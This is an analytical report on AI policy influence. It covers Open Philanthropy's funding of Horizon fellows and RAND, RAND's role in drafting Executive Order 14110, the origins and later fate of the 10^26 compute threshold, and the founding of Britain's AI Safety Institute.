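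Another risk of basing laws on company practice is that companies can change it. The third version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and presents many new goals as public targets instead of firm commitments. Anthropic explains that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. GovAI prefers this honesty to promises that nobody would keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Legislatures would then have less established practice to write into law.

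Leicht sees a tension in Anthropic's strategy. A frontier developer's warning is valuable because the developer has some incentive not to raise false alarms. Once it campaigns for particular laws, listeners have more reason to wonder whether its warnings are also lobbying.

### What would count against the view

If policy influence depends on frontier developers, no rule should last without a developer's consent, and final texts should stay close to what companies already do. Developers disagree with one another, so many bills will have at least one supporter among them, as SB 53 did when Anthropic endorsed it. A law that lasted despite opposition from every large developer would therefore be much stronger evidence against the view than a law that divided them.

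A law's similarity to company practice is also ambiguous evidence, because companies can adopt an outside organization's idea before legislators do, as may have happened with METR's. A law imposing a duty that no developer was already performing would be more informative.

If developers stayed out of policy, supporters of building frontier models would expect weaker laws, because no company would have shown that strong ones were workable, while critics of corporate influence would expect stronger laws. Amodei counts Anthropic as a supporter of all three state laws, so they are not direct evidence of what a legislature would have passed without any developer's backing.

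## The charge that the outside organizations were not independent

Some critics dispute the assumption, shared by both views above, that outside organizations and frontier developers are separate camps. They argue that one donor with money in Anthropic paid for much of the AI policy work in Washington, so a victory for outside experts was partly a victory for a developer. If they are right, policies such as the 2023 executive order are poor evidence of what organizations can win without building models.

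### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Politico made the charge widely known in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its reporters found that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped start in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

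Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

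Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows and host offices choose one another and decide what the fellow will do, and that Horizon turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and notes that some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

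Open Philanthropy's outlook as a donor played some part in how Horizon fellows were recruited. Both organizations said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity in the same document.

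### RAND and the seat on Anthropic's trust

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in July 2024, when he wrote to four agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This 1970 law lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which can keep paying them. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he argued that large AI companies were using these placements to influence policy "from the inside". His examples were staff whose salaries came from Moskovitz and from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Both men had invested in AI companies, but Cruz gave no evidence that a company had arranged the placements.

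That September Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, whose staff had helped draft parts of the executive order. Cruz thought the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he listed what he saw as RAND's ties to those companies, including $16 million from Open Philanthropy, Matheny's place on Horizon's board, and his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five members with no financial interest in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of its board.

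Cruz got some of this wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from a Facebook fortune. He also described Matheny as a current trustee. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a statement by Anthropic that Matheny had left the trust nine months earlier to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But Matheny was a trustee in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order. The trust later appointed Richard Fontaine, the head of another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, so such overlaps have continued.

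The $16 million came from two gifts that Matheny could spend as he chose. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* dates the other $10.5 million to October 2023, the same month as the order, and lists a graduate school and a center for China studies among its uses. The larger gift therefore probably paid for little of the work of drafting the order, though RAND may have expected the money.

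Luke Muehlhauser linked Anthropic and RAND more closely than the trust seat did. He recommended both of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND while he sat on Anthropic's board. An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

RAND's spokesman said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reported that some RAND employees worried the organization had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good and has long taken catastrophic AI risk seriously. The gifts continued after Cruz's letter. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records another $2.5 million in May 2025.

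### Ben Buchanan's move from Georgetown to the White House

Matheny had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, where he used the 1970 law to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the hiring records, which the newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request, and notes that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export limits.

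The records show that taxpayers paid for Buchanan's White House work. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy did help build CSET, the institution he came from. It had provided nearly all of the center's funding, around $100 million by 2021. But it was not the only funder of his program. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in 2019 to the CSET program on AI and cybersecurity that Buchanan directed.

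Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had strictly followed the law and ethics requirements, and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the hiring law to bring in AI experts. This method of hiring is routine, but that doesn't settle whether a particular official had a conflict of interest.

### The argument about present harms

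Some AI researchers had an objection to Open Philanthropy's network that did not depend on Moskovitz's investment in a developer. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress had a very short attention span for technology. If lawmakers acted only once, a law about speculative risks would take the place of one about present harms.

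Both also thought that this focus suited the largest companies. In 2023 several people with ties to Open Philanthropy favored requiring licenses to develop advanced AI. Raji expected that only a few companies could meet the conditions and that licensing would entrench them.

RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study catastrophic and present risks at the same time. Tuna has since said that bias and job losses deserve attention but that her organization can contribute more on the risks of increasingly capable systems (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice*, 2025).

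The displacement argument assumes that lawmakers had little attention to spare and that they would otherwise have spent it on present harms. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is harder to establish, and Congress never used its supposed one chance on a frontier AI law. Donors have also paid for work on both kinds of risk. The Schmidt-funded staff whom Cruz complained about worked in a White House office that was trying to reduce algorithmic discrimination, one of the harms Raji had in mind. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt's philanthropic organization indirectly paid the salary of that office's chief of staff. Comparing committee hearings, staff assignments and abandoned bills before and after 2023 would test the argument better than anything either side has offered.

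### Whether donors directed the work

Cruz and other critics tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether donors told organizations what to do, whether a developer gained from the resulting policies, and whether the organizations would have acted differently without the money.

The public evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy chose people who already agreed with it and then did not direct their work. *Georgetown University*, Open Philanthropy's explanation of the $55 million grant that launched CSET in 2019, calls Matheny "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and says he broadly shared the funder's interest in doing as much good as possible. It also says Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House, and a few months later Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million. The gifts to RAND,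 which Matheny could spend at his discretion, fit the same pattern.

A donor and a think tank that already agree about AI risk will tend to favor the same policies whether or not the donor gives instructions. The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who are already aligned with them. The donor still has influence, because a think tank whose leader changed his mind might reasonably fear losing its next grant. CSET's donor, Open Philanthropy, also changed its own position. In 2019 it worried that AI regulation was premature and that CSET might attract too much of it, but by 2023 Muehlhauser was proposing licenses.

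Grant agreements, renewal conditions and any donor comments on drafts would show whether donors directed the work. For the fellows, the relevant records are Horizon's selection notes and the assignments from host offices. For Buchanan, they are his messages to CSET, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic while he was in government. Cruz asked RAND for some useful material, including the names of everyone who had worked on the order and of staff who had also been paid by another organization. Records of staff loans are harder to assemble because agencies do not have to report the loans to the government's central personnel office.

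### Whether a developer gained

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gave him a possible financial interest in AI policy. In 2023 he promised to put any returns into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) adds that the nonprofit will reinvest the returns. The transfer removed his personal profit, but it came after the policies in dispute, and the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

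The policies did not clearly favor Anthropic. On licensing, the two developers with ties to Open Philanthropy disagreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to require licenses, while the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for frontier models burden rich companies and spare small ones. The state laws passed since then partly support his argument because they exempt developers below a compute threshold. But a company that grows past the threshold must still pay costs that its established rivals can more easily afford.

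Export limits are a stronger example for the critics. American developers gain when Chinese rivals cannot buy the best chips, and Anthropic lobbied for the limits. But OpenAI and Google stood to gain too. CSET's interest in security and China also predates Anthropic, as does Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET.

In October 2025 President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, also accused Anthropic itself of "regulatory capture", which Amodei disputed (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The best evidence on who gained from each rule would be developers' internal estimates of what it would cost them and their rivals. Officials' financial disclosures and recusals would show whether anyone who shaped a rule stood to profit from it.

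### Whether the money changed what the organizations did

The donor's own claims support the critics. In a 2024 post quoted by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that without its AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". He made a stronger claim about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to help analyze a hacking incident involving AI agents in July 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked whether AI safety infrastructure of this kind would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said it "clearly would not".

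He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to doubt in the case of CSET, which got nearly all its money from one donor. RAND, by contrast, was an established institute long before these gifts. On April 19, 2023, a senior RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several people in another philanthropic network. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received its first $5.5 million that same month. Alstott had probably settled on his view before the money arrived, though the money may have given RAND more people to develop and promote such ideas. Dated drafts, staff budgets and the original grant proposals could show how much difference the money made.

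On the available evidence, the money seems to have done more to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risk, and the speed at which they could act, than to change their opinions. It still matters for judging the organizations' influence, because many of them needed a very rich donor even though they did not need a frontier model.

What would have replaced them also matters. Zwetsloot argued that government offices need technical staff partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them. An office that lost its Horizon fellow might have turned to a disinterested expert or to a company.

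### Donations from Anthropic's employees

Moskovitz's Anthropic stake was a small part of his fortune of about $20 billion, but the next group of donors may hold most of their wealth in the company. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a pledge worth roughly $37.8 billion at the company's valuation then. Transformer is a news site funded primarily by Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

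Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." TNW, a technology news site, argues that even without favoritism, independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on how highly investors value AI companies.

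Organizations have responded to this charge differently. METR, which tests frontier models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, while Epoch AI accepts money from large developers. Several other safety nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety, had published no policy on donations from developers' employees.

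## Who proposed the 10^26 reporting threshold, and what became of it

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. RAND, which trains no frontier models, helped draft the order, and its president had proposed a reporting duty six months before it was signed. But the earliest known public mention of 10^26 is in a paper that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write. Dated documents therefore only partly support counting the order as a win for an outside organization.

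### From Senate testimony to the order

In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on April 19, Matheny (2023) suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Under his proposal, companies would have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations", and finished models with more than 100 billion parameters, or weights.

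Bit operations weight each calculation by the length of the numbers in it. In 2023 developers mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, so on the usual reading one ordinary operation counts as 16 bit operations. Matheny's threshold of 10^27 bit operations was therefore equal to about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, somewhat lower than the order's 10^26, although it looks ten times higher. For a developer training with 8-bit numbers, it would have been 1.25 × 10^26, slightly higher than the order's.

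Matheny's limit on parameters was stricter. It would have covered models already on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and has 175 billion parameters.

The 10^26 figure appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that governments need safety standards for the most capable models, ways to see what developers are building, and powers to enforce compliance. An appendix discussed how a law might define these models. One option was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The paper made no definite recommendation, but suggested that the threshold could fall by formula as models improved on standard tests, to keep up with better algorithms.

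The paper was a joint product of developers and outside organizations. Seven of its 24 listed authors, including three of the first six, gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI. Neither Matheny nor his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott was an author, and neither is among the people thanked for comments, who include Anthropic's Jack Clark and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser.

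Alstott, who had circulated a licensing plan in April, presented the 10^26 figure to the Senate on September 19. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, proposed requiring developers to protect models from theft if training used more than 10^26 operations, an amount he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also wanted independent assessors to check these models for threats to national security, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. His proposed reporting duty would have applied to clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips and did not depend on the 10^26 threshold.

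### What the order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested. Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include the results of any tests a company had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence operations and the model's ability to copy itself.

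The duty was only to report. The order did not limit how much compute a developer could use or give officials the power to stop a release if the test results were alarming.

Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported, and set temporary thresholds until it did. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The lower threshold was presumably set because specialized biology models are much smaller but could still help someone design a pathogen. A cluster had to be reported if it could perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

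This cluster threshold was much looser than either RAND proposal. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so a cluster would have needed around 50,000 of them to reach it. Alstott had asked for reports at 10,000 chips and Matheny at 1,000.

The model threshold exempted every AI model on sale when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model at the time, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Companies would have to tell the government about the next generation of models during development. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 had likewise covered only models more powerful than those already released. A White House spokesperson had told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would cover "all future commercial AI models in the US", according to *The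 AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, but most future models would also be far too small to qualify.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can make a similar estimate. The usual formula is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

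6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches Epoch AI's figure. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to cross 10^26. Many models now use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters used.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Clark estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. He assumed H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip per hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million, compared with about $10 million for 10^25. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run.

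### How much of the order came from RAND

A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had done more. Cruz summarized that article in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. By his account, a senior information scientist (Alstott's job title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) goes further and describes RAND as "drafting the final documents", which neither Cruz's account nor RAND's supports.

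Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The order addressed most of their subjects, but in a weaker form.

| What Alstott asked for | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; the Commerce Department proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
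| Developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Developers report what protection they use, with no minimum standard |
| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests |
| A safe harbor for companies and agencies to share safety problems | An advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, but no general safe harbor |
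| Gene-synthesis companies check their customers (fifth recommendation) and screen orders for dangerous sequences (sixth) | A screening framework that becomes compulsory only for buyers with federal research funding |

RAND got policy on most of the subjects it wanted covered, but the measures were weaker than it wanted. A president can use only the powers that Congress has already granted, which probably explains much of the difference.

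RAND has a strong claim to credit for the reporting duty. Matheny proposed the duty and its unusual legal basis three months before the White House announced it was preparing an order, and his staff then worked on the relevant section. Still, Matheny and Alstott had worked in the White House, so the idea may have started there. GovAI also advised the White House in 2023 to have developers report large training runs. Officials would probably have considered a similar duty without RAND, though they might have written it more slowly or based it on a different law.

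The evidence that RAND supplied the number is much weaker. Anderljung and colleagues published it before Alstott used it in public, and he may have been repeating a figure from the White House's own drafts. Several people could also have arrived at 10^26 separately, since it is the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute. The order's more unusual details would be better evidence of who wrote what, but neither RAND testimony mentions, for example, the 10^23 threshold for biology or the requirement that a cluster's connections run at more than 100 gigabits per second.

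RAND's drafts and the White House's edits would settle most of this and might show whether any developer asked for a higher threshold. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, although a president can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years.

The order shows that an outside organization can write text that a government adopts. But it required so little of developers that it is a poor test of whether RAND could have won against their determined opposition.

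### Revocation and survival

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule to replace the temporary arrangements. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and would have required developers to report every quarter. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The order may have been revoked before any company released a model above the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first such model as Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Since the order also covered planned and ongoing training, xAI probably had to report on Grok-3 before the revocation. Reports under the Defense Production Act are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell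 what officials learned from them.

A week before Biden left office, his administration used 10^26 again, in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the rule used the figure to identify "controlled models", which had to meet several requirements. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The White House had meant the figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department chose something better, but it became part of the legal definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

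Federal policy has since moved toward testing what models can do. President Trump's 2026 order on frontier AI, Executive Order 14409, directs national security officials to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Such a benchmark measures one danger more directly than compute does, but developers take part voluntarily.

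Few models are known to exceed 10^26. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about ten by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, but CSIS found only three in May 2026. One likely reason is that developers found ways to improve their models with less compute. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run. This shift also makes some earlier advice outdated. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended not counting post-training compute, partly because it was usually only about 1% of the amount used in the main run.

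Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so with an error of that size, the model's actual training compute could be above the 10^26 threshold.

### The argument over compute as a measure of risk

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, published a paper criticizing compute thresholds. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) quotes her as finding "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk. She called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was a listed author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had suggested 10^26 a year earlier, though not every author endorsed everything in it.

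Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told the same reporter that the number was "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that thresholds do not capture exactly what regulators want, but called that "a poor argument" for governments doing nothing.

Hooker and Aguirre both thought that compute was an imperfect measure of risk. How much that matters depends on what a threshold triggers, and Heim and Koessler accuse Hooker of treating this issue with too little nuance. They recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter, and judged that the executive order mostly did so. LawAI, a legal research group, gave California similar advice.

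The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model above the 10^26 threshold. Under the order, the company could have carried on after reporting the model, so a harmless model above the threshold would have meant some paperwork for its developer.

Failing to require a report on a dangerous model could be much worse than requiring one on a harmless model. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in 2024 that the 10^26 threshold had emerged in "good faith" but was already starting to become obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who used the threshold in California's SB 1047, defended it by saying that tests had shown existing models below it could not cause critical harm. That may have been true of those models,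 but the tests could not guarantee that later models trained with the same amount of compute would be safe.

Anthropic has since provided strong evidence for Jernite's point. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the totals include post-training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, since McCandlish said only "most".

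McCandlish concluded that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

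Lowering the threshold might not work for long. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company, a small developer of coding models, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic compared the models by how well they predicted text held back from training. The run cost about $500,000 and used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3, dozens of times less than even 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's model was not at the frontier, so this does not mean that the most dangerous systems can be built for half a million dollars. But a method that saves this much compute could help a developer with more money train a far more capable model without crossing either threshold.

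## Who brought about the British and American AI safety institutes

At a summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test frontier models. British ministers appointed outsiders to help design and run a new organization. In the United States, outsiders offered proposals and staff to an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. The British case is better evidence of outside influence, but the two men most closely involved were technology investors who did not come from AI safety organizations.

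### How the British taskforce turned to safety

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government called it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The next month it announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy written at GovAI, quotes the taskforce's original aim of securing "sovereign capabilities" and wide adoption of safe models. Ministers spoke about safety from the start, but they mainly wanted economic growth.

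Critics outside government instead asked for a pause in training and new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March. One signatory was Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur who had invested in more than 50 AI companies. In April he warned in a Financial Times essay that the race toward "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy the human race. Two months later the government made him head of the taskforce. According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he worked without pay and agreed to sell his stakes in companies building foundation models.

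Hogarth's essay may have helped him get the job, but it is unlikely to have caused the taskforce, which the government announced in the same month. Matt Clifford has a stronger claim to credit for its design, since TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) reports that he helped design it in the spring of 2023. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in startups, and chaired a government agency for ambitious research. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. The taskforce was modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, and the government promised it the same "agility and delegated authority" when it announced Hogarth's appointment in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

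The taskforce's purpose changed between April and the autumn, and when it became the AI Safety Institute in November, it kept only the safety work. Finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capabilities went back to the science ministry, according to the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Outsiders probably had more influence on this change than on the original decision to spend £100 million.

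Think tanks also offered designs. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel. It would test advanced models, study how to control them, and recruit leading scientists. Allied countries could join, and Sentinel would eventually supply the expertise for an international regulator. Developers would hand over details of their models, either because they had pledged to or because the law required it.

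The government's institute resembles Sentinel, the laboratory proposed by the Tony Blair Institute, in its testing, recruitment and foreign partnerships. But the government's taskforce was already funded when the proposal came out, so Sentinel was not the origin of the government's effort, though it may have strengthened the case for a permanent laboratory. The government also left out the most demanding parts of the proposal. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Sentinel to have enough money to work at the cutting edge, citing DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a comparison, because it thought a laboratory too small to matter globally would be worse than none.

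### Sunak and the heads of the developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting from the accounts of two people who knew about it. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release.

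The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized that declaration and published it on May 30. But TIME's chronology puts the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's June 12 speech, or roughly a week before the declaration was published. Sunak may have already known about the declaration, or TIME's sources may have combined two conversations. If he had seen it, an outside organization helped set the agenda for a meeting it did not attend. However, the declaration was a single sentence, and much of its influence came from the developers who signed it.

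Accounts of who wanted the summit also differ. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three chief executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME reports that Sunak invited them to one his government was already planning. Both accounts may be true, and a House of Lords committee had already suggested a London summit on AI ethics in 2018. Hassabis had another chance to persuade Sunak in 2023, when, the New Statesman (2026) reports, he briefed the prime minister on whether AI posed an existential threat.

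Sunak had his own reasons to act. He said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain has fewer large AI companies than the United States and a smaller market than the EU, but it could still play a role through testing and diplomacy, neither of which required him to pass a law that might drive investors away. Gill, writing for a think tank that studies how British government works, called the summit "a big play by the prime minister" in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*.

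Without any outside organization, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce, and perhaps a summit, but a government laboratory focused on catastrophic risk by the end of the year would have been less likely. Hogarth and Clifford had no frontier model, but they had wealth, contacts in the industry and a prime minister who wanted their help. Few advocacy groups have any of these.

### From the taskforce to the institute

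Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. When he arrived in June 2023, the science ministry had one researcher with experience in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join that April. In the taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts, so this new official may have been partly responsible for the turn toward safety.

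The progress report, by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), came out on September 7, the day the taskforce took that name. "Frontier AI" had become a common term over the summer, helped by the July paper in which GovAI researchers and developers' employees discussed the 10^26 threshold. The report also shows how much the taskforce relied on outside organizations:

- Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before co-founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. They sat beside the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Clifford was vice chair.
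- Its partners included ARC Evals (now METR), the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Jeff Alstott's team at RAND also took part, in the same months in which RAND was advising the White House.
- Its recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft, but also from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in California.

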